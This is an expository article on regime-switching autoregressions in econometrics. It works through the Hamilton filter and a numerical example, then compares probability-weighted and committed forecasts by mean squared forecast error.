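# Forecasting with regime-switching autoregressions: mixing the regimes' forecasts or committing to the most likely regime

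## What is a regime-switching autoregression, and what are soft and hard forecasts?

A regime-switching autoregression is a statistical model for a series of numbers recorded over time, such as quarterly economic growth, whose behaviour changes now and then. The model assumes that the series moves between a small number of regimes, or states, each with its own forecasting equation. Forecasters cannot observe the regimes directly, so they have to infer from the series which one is probably in force. Economists use such models for recessions and expansions, interest rates and exchange rates. The manual for Stata's *mswitch*, a command that fits these models, also lists applications to the moods of people with bipolar disorder and the spread of infectious disease.

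Because the current regime is uncertain, the model produces one forecast per regime. A soft forecast averages these, weighting each by the estimated probability of its regime. A hard forecast uses only the forecast for the most likely regime. The two can differ widely, and when the probabilities and the equations are estimated, it is not obvious which will be more accurate.

### The model

An ordinary autoregression predicts a series from its own past. With one lag it reads

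yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where yₜ is the value at date t, c is an intercept, φ (the lag coefficient) is the share of the previous value that carries over, and εₜ is noise, a random shock with mean zero. If c is 1, φ is 0.2 and the last value was 0.5, the forecast is 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. Over a long stretch the series hovers around c/(1 − φ), which here is 1.25.

Now suppose the average level of the series drops. An analyst could simply fit a new intercept from that date on. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, grants that this may repair the forecasts but finds it unsatisfactory as an account of how the data arose, since it treats the break as something anyone could have foreseen with certainty from the start. Some imperfectly predictable force must have produced the change, and the change may well reverse. So the model needs a random variable sₜ for the regime, and an intercept that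 depends on it:

yₜ = c(sₜ) + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

With two regimes, the intercept is c₁ when sₜ = 1 and c₂ when sₜ = 2. The lag coefficient and the noise variance can also switch, but the simplest case is to switch only the intercept.

The model also needs a rule for how regimes follow one another, usually a Markov chain. Song and Woźniak (2020) explain in *Markov Switching* that under a Markov chain, the probability of each regime next period depends only on the current regime, not on how long it has lasted. These probabilities form the transition matrix.

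We use one numerical example throughout. State 1 has intercept 1 and state 2 has intercept −1. Both have a lag coefficient of 0.2 and noise with variance 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5). The probability of staying in the same state from one period to the next is 0.95 for state 1 and 0.85 for state 2.

| Regime now | State 1 next period | State 2 next period |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
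| State 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Each row of the matrix sums to one. EViews' *User's Guide* uses this layout, but Hamilton transposes the matrix so that the columns sum to one. It helps to check the layout before copying a formula from either.

The two staying probabilities, p₁₁ and p₂₂, determine several other quantities. A spell in state 1 lasts 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 periods on average, and a spell in state 2 a little under seven. The long-run probability of state 1, the share of time the process spends there over a very long period, is (1 − p₂₂)/(2 − p₁₁ − p₂₂) = 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Persistence, the tendency of a regime to last, is measured by p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1 = 0.80. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, uses the same measure and proves that detecting the current regime does not help predict later ones if regimes are independent from one period to the next,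 which in the two-state case means zero persistence.

Goldfeld and Quandt introduced Markov-switching regressions to econometrics in 1973. By the early 1980s, speech-recognition researchers were using autoregressive versions, which they called hidden Markov models. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, provided a practical algorithm for estimation and forecasting and applied it to postwar US real gross national product (GNP). In the estimates, growth alternated between a positive and a negative rate, and a typical recession permanently lowered GNP by 3%.

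Stata's replication of that model, on 131 quarters ending in 1984, gives average growth of 1.16% a quarter in expansions and −0.36% in recessions, with staying probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.75. *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example for the Python package statsmodels, reports the same transition probabilities. The estimates are imprecise. The expected length of a recession is about four quarters, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 9.5. A sample like this contains few changes of regime, which is why, according to Hamilton, most applications use only two or three regimes and hold the transition probabilities constant. The two growth rates are also only about two noise standard deviations apart. The intercepts in the running example are four apart, which makes its states easier to distinguish.

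The 1989 model differs from the running example in that its mean switches instead of its intercept. Only the deviation from the old regime's mean carries over to the next quarter, so the series jumps to its new level as soon as the regime changes. With a switching intercept, the shift takes a few periods. A series at 1.25 when state 2 begins has an expected value of −0.75 in the first period, −1.15 in the second and −1.23 in the third, and it approaches −1.25 after that. With a switching mean, the forecaster must also keep track of past regimes, because the forecast depends on which mean applied last period. Two states and one lag give four combinations of current and past regimes, and the four lags of the GNP model give 32.

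The regimes a model finds also depend on what else is in the equation. In an example in Stata's manual, a model of the US federal funds rate with only a switching mean has a moderate-rate state averaging 3.7% and a high-rate state averaging 9.6%. The probabilities of staying in each state are 0.98 and 0.95. When the model also includes the lagged interest rate, with a coefficient that may switch, these probabilities fall to 0.64 and 0.87, because the lag now accounts for much of the slow movement that the regimes had captured.

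### Inferring the regime: the Hamilton filter

The probability of a regime at a given date depends on the data used to calculate it. The predicted probability uses only data up to an earlier date. The filtered probability uses data up to and including the date itself, and the smoothed probability uses the whole sample, including later observations. At the last date in the sample there are no later observations, so the filtered and smoothed probabilities are the same. A forecaster at that date starts from the filtered probability and uses it to calculate predicted probabilities for future dates.

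The Hamilton filter computes these numbers one date at a time, repeating a calculation that *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) presents as an application of Bayes's rule. In the running example, the last value of the series is 0.5 and the filtered probability of state 1 is 0.7.

The cycle begins by predicting the next state. The process will be in state 1 next period if it is in state 1 now and stays there, or if it is in state 2 now and switches. The predicted probability of state 1 is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.71, which leaves 0.29 for state 2.

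Suppose the new observation is 0. The forecast was 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 under state 1 and −1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.9 under state 2. The filter weights each regime by how well it explains the observation, measured by the height of the regime's bell curve at the observed value. With a normal density of variance 0.25, that height is 0.071 for state 1 and 0.158 for state 2. The observation therefore favours state 2 by a factor of about 2.2, because 0 is a little closer to −0.9 than to 1.1.

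What remains is to renormalise. Multiplying each predicted probability by its density gives 0.71 × 0.071 = 0.0504 for state 1 and 0.29 × 0.158 = 0.0458 for state 2. These do not sum to one, so the filter divides each by their total, 0.0962. The new filtered probability of state 1 is 0.52. In general form, with f for the density,

Pr(sₜ = j | data to t) = Pr(sₜ = j | data to t−1) × f(yₜ | sₜ = j, data to t−1) / f(yₜ | data to t−1)

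where the denominator is the sum of the numerators over all the regimes. The result feeds straight into the next cycle, whose predicted probability of state 1 is 0.524 × 0.95 + 0.476 × 0.15 = 0.57.

An observation of zero is unusually ambiguous in this example. A new value of 1.0 would have raised the filtered probability of state 1 above 0.999, and a value of −0.5 would have lowered it to 0.02. Because the regimes are so well separated, uncertainty about the latest period's regime rarely lasts long. But even a forecaster certain of being in state 2 must allow a 15% chance of leaving it in the next period.

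The recursion can start from the long-run probabilities (0.75 and 0.25 here), equal probabilities, or a starting value that the analyst estimates along with the other parameters. The denominator is the density that the model assigned to the new observation before it arrived. Summing its logarithm over all dates gives the log likelihood, and the analyst estimates the intercepts, the lag coefficient, the noise variance and the transition probabilities by finding the values that maximize this sum.

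Smoothing works backward through the dates. After a zero is observed, the probability that the process was in state 1 one period earlier drops from 0.70 to 0.55, because a value that low is some evidence that state 2 had already begun. This revision comes too late for the forecast but is useful for dating past regimes. Hamilton reports that recession probabilities calculated with one extra quarter of data and published each quarter since 2005, without revision, tracked the official US recession dates very well.

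### The two forecasts

Write m₁ and m₂ for the regime-specific predictors, the forecasts one would make if next period's regime were known. Write p for the predicted probability of state 1 next period. The two forecasts are then

soft forecast = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₂

hard forecast = m₁ if p is above one half, and m₂ if it is below

With more than two regimes, the soft forecast weights each regime's forecast by that regime's predicted probability and adds the results, while the hard forecast uses only the forecast from the regime with the highest predicted probability. In the running example, before the next observation arrives, m₁ is 1.1, m₂ is −0.9 and p is 0.71. The soft forecast is therefore 0.71 × 1.1 − 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.52, and the hard forecast is 1.1.

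The difference m₁ − m₂ is the regime gap, here 2. The soft forecast equals m₂ plus p times the gap, so it rises linearly from −0.9 to 1.1 as p goes from zero to one. The hard forecast is the same formula with p rounded to zero or one, so it stays at −0.9 until p reaches one half and then jumps to 1.1.

Forecasts use the regime probabilities for the period being forecast, which can favor a different regime from the filtered probabilities. Suppose the filter gives state 1 a probability of 0.46. State 2 is then more likely now, but the predicted probability of state 1 is 0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.15 = 0.52, because state 1 tends to last longer. The hard forecast is therefore the predictor for state 1.

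Neither regime predicts 0.52, and an outcome close to 1.1 is about twice as likely as one equally close to 0.52. The argument for the soft forecast is about average error, usually measured by the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), which is the average squared difference between outcome and forecast over many forecasts. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Hamilton notes that the conditional expectation, the average outcome given everything observed so far, has the smallest mean squared error of any forecast that uses the same data. Krolzig writes out that expectation for switching models, and for one period ahead it is exactly the probability-weighted average of the regimes' forecasts.

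So a forecaster who has the right model, with the right parameter values, cannot beat the soft forecast on MSFE. Even this optimal forecast has errors, which Krolzig attributes to the noise, unpredictable regime changes, and uncertainty about the current regime. Estimating the parameters adds further error. It also means that the soft forecast is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest MSFE, because the guarantee applies only when the true predictors are averaged using the true probabilities, and in practice the forecaster has estimates of both.

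### Fitting, inference and forecast

The choice between mixing and committing comes up at three separate points in the work, and a forecaster can answer it differently at each.

The choice between soft and hard methods first arises in fitting the regimes, because estimating a regime's coefficients requires knowing which observations belong to it. A hard method assigns every date to one regime. According to Stata's manual, if the switching dates are known, the model reduces to an ordinary regression with a dummy variable for the regime. Hamilton does something similar with the official US recession dates. He finds that growth averaged 4.5% a year in expansion quarters, and that an expansion quarter was followed by another 95% of the time. Maximum likelihood estimates, which don't use the official dates, were very similar.

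A soft method counts every observation towards every regime, weighted by the smoothed probability of that regime at that date. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm computes these probabilities from the current coefficients, re-estimates the coefficients by regressions weighted with the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Whether other weights would forecast better is a separate question. The Gibbs sampler, a simulation method from Bayesian statistics, is harder to classify. In each round it draws a single regime for every date and fits each regime only to its own dates, but it redraws the regimes over many rounds, so the combined results still reflect the uncertainty about them.

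A soft inference about the current state keeps the filtered probability of 0.7, while a hard one puts the process in state 1 and treats that as certain. (In some related models an observed variable determines the regime, so this choice does not arise.) A forecaster who makes the hard inference can still mix the regimes' forecasts. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 and then applying the transition matrix gives state 1 a predicted probability of 0.95, and the forecast is 0.95 × 1.1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 1.0. This lies between the soft forecast of 0.52 and the hard forecast of 1.1, but much closer to the hard one.

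The main question is whether to forecast 0.52 or 1.1, given the same fitted equations and the same predicted probability of 0.71. A fair comparison holds the fitting and the inference fixed, because otherwise a difference in accuracy might come from better coefficients or a better filter.

Standard practice with these models is soft at all three points. To make what Boot and Pick (2016) call the standard forecast in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, a forecaster estimates each regime's coefficients by a regression weighted with smoothed probabilities, then combines the regimes' forecasts using the predicted probabilities. Stata also averages the state-specific forecasts by the estimated probabilities, and by default it uses only past data to estimate them, according to its manual for *mswitch postestimation*. The Python package statsmodels also predicts with a weighted average,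 but its default weights are the smoothed probabilities, which draw on later observations within the sample. Its fitted values can therefore look more accurate than any forecast that could have been made at the time. Stata users who want a hard forecast have to request the state-specific predictions and the one-step-ahead probabilities separately, then pick the more likely regime's prediction for each date.

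## If the state probabilities are right, how much does a hard forecast lose?

When the probabilities and predictors are correct, no forecast has a lower MSFE than the soft forecast. The proof takes a few lines and also shows how much any other forecast loses.

### Why no forecast beats the average

Call the next value y, and let μ be its conditional mean, the average of y given all the data so far. Let f be any forecast that one could compute from the same data. Its error has two parts:

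y − f = (y − μ) + (μ − f)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − f). Once the data are in hand, μ − f is a fixed number, while y − μ averages zero by the definition of μ. The cross term therefore averages zero too, which leaves

MSFE of f = variance of y given the data + (μ − f)²

Only the squared distance at the end depends on f. It is zero when f equals μ and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean has the smallest MSFE possible with the given data. The excess error of any other forecast, its MSFE minus this minimum, is its squared distance from the conditional mean.

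With probability p, the next period is in state 1, where y has mean m₁. Otherwise it is in state 2, where y has mean m₂. The overall mean μ is therefore p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₂, which is the soft forecast. The transition probabilities don't have to be constant. *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* (2026) uses the same average in three-regime models where they change over time.

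### What committing costs

From here on, let p be the predicted probability of the likelier state, whichever that is, and let D be the regime gap.

The soft forecast lies (1 − p)D from the likelier state's predictor and pD from the other one. Leaving the noise aside, it misses by (1 − p)D with probability p and by pD with probability 1 − p. The average squared miss is

p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

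This is the unavoidable regime uncertainty. No forecast based on the same data can remove it.

The hard forecast is the likelier state's predictor, so its distance from the conditional mean is (1 − p)D and its excess error is (1 − p)²D². Adding the unavoidable part gives a total of (1 − p)D². This matches a direct calculation, since the hard forecast makes no regime error with probability p and misses by the full gap D with probability 1 − p.

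In the running example, p is 0.71 and D is 2. The unavoidable regime uncertainty is 0.71 × 0.29 × 4 = 0.82, the hard forecast's excess error is 0.29² × 4 = 0.34, and the two add up to 1.16. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives an MSFE of 1.07 for the soft forecast and 1.41 for the hard one, which is 31% higher.

Even so, the hard forecast is closer to the outcome slightly more often, about 51% of the time. Its MSFE is higher because it misses by about 2 when state 2 occurs, while the soft forecast misses by about 1.4.

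The table gives the cost at other probabilities. The last three columns use the gap and noise variance of the running example.

| Probability of likelier state | Unavoidable regime uncertainty | Hard excess error | Soft MSFE | Hard MSFE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 D² | 0.25 D² | 1.25 | 2.25 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 0.24 D² | 0.16 D² | 1.21 | 1.85 | 53% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 D² | 0.09 D² | 1.09 | 1.45 | 33% |
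| 0.80 | 0.16 D² | 0.04 D² | 0.89 | 1.05 | 18% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 D² | 0.01 D² | 0.61 | 0.65 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 D² | 0.0025 D² | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 D² | 0.0001 D² | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.1% |

The excess error is proportional to the square of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the more likely regime, so it is large when p is near 0.5 and trivial when p is above 0.95. The gap D between the two regimes' forecasts matters as much as the probability. In the running example D is always 2, because both regimes have the same lag coefficient. If the lag coefficient also switches, D depends on the last value of the series, so committing at the same p can add little error in one quarter and a lot in the next.

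How much a hard forecast loses on average therefore depends on how often the forecaster is unsure of the regime. If the current regime were always known, the more likely state's probability would be 0.95 three quarters of the time and 0.85 the rest of the time. The average MSFE would then be 0.52 for the soft forecast and 0.55 for the hard one. In practice, the filter sometimes leaves the current regime uncertain, which raises the average difference above 0.03, though not by much when the regimes are this far apart.

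Simulations support that last point. Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, simulated several switching models, one of them with the same intercepts, lag coefficient and transition probabilities as the running example. They used Krolzig's decomposition to split the soft forecast's errors by cause. Uncertainty about current and past regimes contributed almost nothing. At one step ahead, the noise contributed the most error, followed by unforeseeable regime changes.

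The balance can be quite different on a particular date. When the filtered probability is 0.7, as in the running example, about two thirds of the 0.82 comes from uncertainty about the current regime and the rest from the chance of a switch before the next period.

With more than two states, the hard forecast's excess error is

(mₖ − Σⱼ pⱼmⱼ)²

where k is the most likely state, mⱼ and pⱼ are the predictor and predicted probability of state j, and the sum runs over all the states. The probability of the chosen state no longer settles the matter, because the other predictors may lie on both sides of it. Take three states with predictors of 2, 0 and −2. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the most likely state's predictor is 0 and so is the soft forecast, and committing costs nothing at all. Change the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the hard forecast is 2 while the soft forecast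 is 0.2. The excess error is now 3.24, although the favourite has the same probability as before.

### Ignoring the filter altogether

A forecaster could also skip inferring the current regime and always weight the predictors by the long-run probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25 in the running example. This often beats committing to the most likely regime.

If a forecaster gives the likelier state a weight of w when its probability is p, the forecast lies (w − p)D from the conditional mean and has an excess error of (w − p)²D². A hard forecast sets w to 1. The fixed-weight forecast sets it to π, the long-run probability of that state. The hard forecast is therefore worse whenever p is closer to π than to 1, which means whenever

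p < (1 + π)/2

For state 1 this threshold is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875, and for state 2 it is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. In terms of filtered probabilities, the forecaster must be about 91% sure that the process is in state 1 now, or 72% sure that it is in state 2, for the hard forecast to beat the fixed-weight forecast. At p = 0.71 the fixed-weight forecast is 0.60, close to the soft forecast of 0.52. The fixed-weight forecast's MSFE is 1.08, compared with 1.41 for the hard forecast.

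In this example, the ranking reverses over a long run of forecasts. The fixed weights have an average MSFE of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 × 4 = 1.00, nearly double the hard forecast's 0.55 when the current regime is known. The filtered probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on most dates, so ignoring them makes forecasts much less accurate.

The reversal depends on persistence. When the current regime is known, the probability of staying in it is π + ρ(1 − π), where ρ is persistence. In either state, this exceeds the threshold only if ρ is above one half. The running example has persistence of 0.8, well above that level. If persistence is below one half, a hard forecast does worse than the fixed weights even when the current regime is always known. The soft forecast does at least as well as the fixed weights at any persistence, and the two are identical only when persistence is zero or the regimes predict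 the same value.

A linear autoregression fitted to the whole sample is harder to beat than fixed weights, because the latest value of the series already carries some information about the regime. Clements, Franses and Swanson (2003), in *Forecasting economic and financial time-series with non-linear models*, describe a case where the latest value carries nearly all of that information. In a switching-mean model with one lag, the filter's contribution to the forecast is proportional to persistence minus the lag coefficient. For US output growth, Clements and Krolzig had estimated persistence of 0.65 and a corresponding autoregressive root of 0.64, so the soft forecast was almost the same as a linear one.

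In simulations by Bessec and Bouabdallah, for the design that resembles the running example, the soft forecast's root mean squared error one step ahead was 6 to 7% below that of a linear autoregression, with all parameters estimated. This is a 12 to 14% reduction in mean squared forecast error (MSFE). Committing to one regime raises the MSFE by about 6% in the running example even when the current regime is known, so a hard forecast would lose a good part of that gain.

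### How the true model can lose to a random walk

In the best-known analysis of this kind, *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, Dacco and Satchell (1999) tried to explain why switching models fit exchange rates well within the sample but usually lose to a random walk outside it. They concluded that even the true model can lose if it has a small rate of error in calling the next regime.

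They used the segmented trend model, which Engel's *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?* (1994) describes as a random walk whose drift depends on the state. The exchange rate tends to rise in one regime and fall in the other. The model has no lags, so each regime's forecast of the next change is its drift, μ₁ or μ₂.

O'Toole (2009), in *Exchange Rate Forecasts and Stochastic Trend Breaks*, a doctoral thesis, sets out their forecasting rule. The forecaster knows both drifts, decides which state comes next, and forecasts μ₁ or μ₂ accordingly. This is a hard forecast. If q is the share of periods in which the forecaster names the wrong state, then

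MSFE of the hard forecast = noise + q(μ₁ − μ₂)²

MSFE of the random walk = noise + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The hard forecast does no better than the random walk if q ≥ π(1 − π). O'Toole states this for equal noise variances, but it also holds for unequal ones. The noise depends on which regime occurs, not on which one the forecaster named, so it adds the same amount to both forecasts' errors.

The random walk in this comparison has a drift equal to the long-run average change, so it is the same as the fixed-weight forecast. The condition is again the threshold on p, averaged over time. A random walk without drift is easier to beat because its MSFE also includes the square of that average change.

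The limit on wrong calls is highest, at 25%, when both regimes are equally common. It is just under 19% with long-run probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and below 5% if one regime prevails 95% of the time. Some wrong calls are inevitable, since even a forecaster who knows the current regime cannot foresee a switch. Missed switches alone make 7.5% of calls wrong with the running example's transition probabilities, and about 14% with the staying probabilities of roughly 0.90 and 0.75 estimated for US GNP. The limit for US GNP is 20%, so, ignoring that model's lags, the filter can make only a few mistakes of its own. The margin can be wider for exchange rates. O'Toole estimated staying probabilities of about 0.89 for both regimes of the Australian dollar in weekly data, which implies 11% of wrong calls from missed switches against a limit of 25%, although he first had to remove the fastest movements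 from the data.

None of this applies to a soft forecast with correct probabilities. Suppose each regime continues into the next period with probability 0.7 and the forecaster always knows the current one. The regime part of the MSFE is then 0.30 D² for the true model's hard forecast, 0.25 D² for the random walk with drift, and 0.21 D² for the true model's soft forecast.

Later accounts often miss this distinction. Bessec and Bouabdallah cite the result as a theoretical explanation for the poor record of switching models in general, but then study soft forecasts, which it does not cover. Guidolin (2012), in *Markov Switching Models in Empirical Finance*, cites the paper as a warning that the process may change after the sample ends, but in the segmented trend analysis the model is true throughout. O'Toole himself later calls the hard forecast optimal. He measures how difficult a period is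 to forecast by how much this forecast's MSFE exceeds the random walk's. If the forecast were optimal, that difference could not be positive on average, because the forecaster could have used the random walk instead.

One way to reduce the loss from a hard forecast is to choose the wrong regime less often. Yuan (2014), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates*, argues that brief fluctuations in noisy data cause a standard switching model to falsely detect regime changes, so he smooths the series before fitting the model. Averaging the regimes' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is simpler and removes the excess error if those probabilities are correct.

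Dacco and Satchell questioned the leading role of the random walk hypothesis for exchange rates. Their algebra supports this, since a random walk can forecast better than other models without being the true process. They also suggested that mean squared error is the wrong way to judge non-linear models. Their analysis supports this less, because the soft forecast from the same model would have passed the test that the hard forecast failed.

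## When can committing to one regime win? Bias, variance and wrong probabilities

Forecasters have to estimate the probabilities and the predictors, so a hard forecast can sometimes beat the soft one. This usually requires that the estimated probabilities be too even, or that the less likely regime's predictor be so imprecise that the forecaster does better to ignore it.

### Which forecast is biased?

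Averaging biases the forecast for a given state, which is a common argument for committing. In the running example, the soft forecast is 0.52 and the hard forecast is state 1's predictor, 1.1. If state 1 occurs, the soft forecast is 0.58 too low on average because it includes state 2's lower predictor, while the hard forecast is off only by the noise. If state 2 occurs, the soft forecast is 1.42 too high on average and the hard forecast is 2 too high.

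But the forecaster doesn't know which state will occur, so the average error must be taken over both. State 1 has a probability of 0.71, so the soft forecast's average error is −0.71 × 0.58 + 0.29 × 1.42 = 0, and the hard forecast's is 0.29 × 2 = 0.58. Given the available data, the soft forecast is unbiased and the hard forecast has a bias of (1 − p)D towards the likelier regime. The hard forecast's excess error, (1 − p)²D², is the square of that bias.

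Averaging the errors over a long record may not reveal the bias. In the running example, a forecaster who always knows the current regime and commits is 0.10 too high on average in state 1 and 0.30 too low in state 2. State 1 prevails three quarters of the time, so the two biases cancel exactly in the overall average, but their squares still raise the MSFE.

### Weights that are too flat

Suppose the forecaster gives the favoured state a weight of w when its true probability is p. With two states and correct predictors, the excess error is again (w − p)²D² for the soft forecast and (1 − p)²D² for the hard one, which gives the favoured state a weight of 1. The hard forecast therefore wins only if w is further from p than 1 is. An overconfident weight lies between p and 1, so overconfidence is no reason to commit to one regime. For example, if p is 0.80 and w is 0.95, the excess errors are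 0.0225 D² for the soft forecast and 0.04 D² for the hard one. The same holds when the weights favour the wrong state. If p is only 0.4 and w is 0.9, the excess errors are 0.25 D² and 0.36 D².

The weight has to be too low instead, and by more than 1 − p. The condition for the hard forecast to win is

w < 2p − 1

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the process is in state 1 but estimates that state's staying probability at 0.80 when it is really 0.95. The condition holds, because 0.80 is below 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The soft forecast has an excess error of 0.0225 D², and the hard forecast has only 0.0025 D². With the running example's gap of 2 and noise variance of 0.25, the MSFE is 0.53 for the soft forecast and 0.45 for the hard one. Weights built from distances instead of probabilities can also be too close to equal.

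The favoured state's weight w is above one half by definition, so for the hard forecast to win, 2p − 1 must also be above one half, which means p must be above 0.75. When the true probability is 0.71, as in the running example, no error in the weights can make the hard forecast better. Committing helps only when the next regime is fairly certain and the forecaster gives that regime too little weight. For a given w, the gain is largest when p is 1, where it equals (1 − w)²D², or 0.04 D² at a weight of 0.80, while a hard forecast made when the two states are equally likely loses 0.25 D².

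### Random error in the weights

Weights also vary by chance because they depend on estimates from one sample. If w has variance s² around its average, the soft forecast's expected excess error rises by s²D². A chance error in w affects the hard forecast only if it moves w across one half, but then the forecast jumps by the whole gap.

Suppose the filtered probability of state 1 is 0.46 and its staying probability is 0.95. The predicted probability is 0.518, the soft forecast is 0.14 and the hard forecast is 1.1. If the staying probability is instead estimated at 0.90, the predicted probability is 0.495. The soft forecast falls to 0.09, while the hard forecast falls to −0.9.

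If q is the chance that the forecaster picks the less likely state, the hard forecast's expected excess error is

[(1 − p)² + q(2p − 1)]D²

q is the probability that the estimate falls on the wrong side of one half, as *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains for classification in general. If p is 0.6 and the estimate is normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, q is about 16%. The expected excess error is then 0.19 D² for the hard forecast and 0.01 D² for the soft one.

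Rounding can help when p is far from one half. Suppose p is 0.95 and the estimated weight is 1 three times out of four and 0.80 the fourth time. The weight is right on average, but its variation raises the soft forecast's average excess error to 0.0075 D². The hard forecast rounds every weight to 1, so its excess error is only 0.0025 D². Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, found that the bias and variance of estimated probabilities combine very differently in classification error than in the squared error of the probabilities. A badly estimated probability can still give the right classification, as long as it stays on the right side of one half. But MSFE also depends on the size of each miss, so good classification does not guarantee a low MSFE.

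Analysts who choose between regression models face the same instability. *Combining linear regression models* measures it by making small changes to the sample. Estimates from a single selected model can change a great deal, and combining the models substantially reduces these changes. In the simulations in *Regression with Multiple Candidate Models* (Yang, 2003), selection did well relative to mixing only when noise was low.

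### Error in the regimes' forecasts

The predictors m₁ and m₂ contain estimation error too. Call the error variances v₁ and v₂, and suppose that the errors are independent of each other and average zero. With a weight of w on state 1, the soft forecast inherits a variance of

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

The hard forecast inherits all of v₁ or all of v₂. (Where the regimes share a coefficient, as in the running example, part of the error is common to both predictors. Averaging doesn't reduce that part.)

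This matters most when one regime is rare. Suppose state 2 has occurred only a few times, so v₂ is 0.5 while v₁ is 0.05. Suppose also that state 2 now has probability 0.6. The soft forecast's variance is 0.4² × 0.05 + 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.19. The hard forecast uses only state 2's poorly estimated predictor, so its variance is 0.50. It also has the usual excess error from committing, 0.16 D².

If state 1 is the one with a probability of 0.6, the variances are 0.10 for the soft forecast and 0.05 for the hard one, because committing now leaves the imprecise predictor out. With correct weights and p as the probability of state 1, the hard forecast has the lower MSFE if

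D² < v₂ − v₁(1 + p)/(1 − p)

Here the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.3, so the gap must be below about 0.55, which is smaller than the standard error of state 2's predictor, 0.71. With a gap this small, the forecaster can hardly tell the regimes' forecasts apart, and a model without regimes might do as well. The regimes also look further apart in the estimates than they are, because the expected square of the estimated gap is D² + v₁ + v₂.

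Committing is seldom the best response to imprecise predictors, however. The weight on state 1 that minimises the MSFE is

(pD² + v₂)/(D² + v₁ + v₂)

When state 1 has a probability of 0.4 and the gap is 2, this weight is 0.46. With a gap of 1 it is 0.58, so the less likely regime should get the larger weight because its predictor is much more precise. If both predictors are equally imprecise, the best weights are closer to equal than the probabilities are. Boot and Pick deal with the imprecision earlier, by reweighting the observations used for fitting.

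A simulation shows how large estimation error can be in samples of a realistic size. Ang and Bekaert (2002), in *Regime Switches in Interest Rates*, generated 1,000 samples from a switching model of the short-term interest rate and the term spread (the long rate minus the short rate). Each sample had 267 months for estimation and 30 for forecasting. They fitted two models with regimes and two without. In 55% of the samples, a model without regimes forecast the short rate best, even though the true process had them. The fitted switching models also overestimated the average short rate, at 8.5% and 8.9%, while the models without regimes came within 0.1 points of the true 7.3%.

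None of the four models was the true one, because Ang and Bekaert held the transition probabilities constant in the fitted switching models. They could not include the true model because its estimation so often failed to converge, even when started from the true parameter values. The simulation supports ignoring the regimes in small samples, but not committing to one of them, since that forecast uses the same poorly estimated coefficients as the mixture.

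### Checking the probabilities

A reliability table can show whether the weights are too flat. It groups past forecasts by the probability they gave a state and compares that probability with how often the state occurred. The weights are calibrated if the two agree. The invented record below has 200 forecasts, 40 at each weight, from a simulation in which the analyst knows the states. The excess errors are calculated with each observed frequency as the true probability.

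| Weight on favoured state | Times it occurred | Frequency | Soft excess error | Hard excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.0025 D² | 0.16 D² |
| 0.65 | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.01 D² | 0.0625 D² |
| 0.75 | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.0225 D² | 0.01 D² |
| 0.85 | 38 of 40 | 0.95 | 0.01 D² | 0.0025 D² |
| 0.95 | 40 of 40 | 1.00 | 0.0025 D² | 0 |

The weights are too flat in every row, and the hard forecast has the smaller error in the last three. Its average excess error is still 0.047 D², about five times the soft forecast's 0.0095 D², because its small gains where the regime is nearly certain don't make up for its large losses elsewhere.

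A table like this needs many forecasts. With 40 independent forecasts and a true probability of 0.9, the observed frequency has a standard error of almost 0.05, which is enough to change which method wins in a row of the table. Regimes persist, so 40 forecasts from neighbouring dates carry even less information. *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* replaces the groups with a smooth curve from a kernel estimator, which averages over forecasts with similar probabilities and uses the data more efficiently.

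The Brier score condenses the record into one number. It is the average of (w − s)², where s is 1 if the state occurred and 0 if it did not. With correct predictors and a constant gap, it translates directly into forecast error:

MSFE of the soft forecast = noise + D² × Brier score

Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 turns their Brier score into the share of wrong calls. The hard forecast therefore beats the soft forecast over a whole record if the share of wrong calls is below the Brier score of the unrounded weights. In the invented record, the share of wrong calls is 0.16 and the Brier score is 0.1225, so the soft forecast wins. If the gap between the regimes' forecasts varies over time, both measures should weight each date by its squared gap.

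Ang and Bekaert proposed a measure of how sharply a model separates the regimes. Their regime classification measure for two states is

RCM = 400 × average of p(1 − p)

where p is the smoothed probability of one state. It is 0 if every probability is 0 or 1, and 100 if every probability is one half. In their simplest switching models it was 10 for US interest rates, 23 for German rates and 43 for British rates. Adding US information to the British model brought the British figure down to between 24 and 28.

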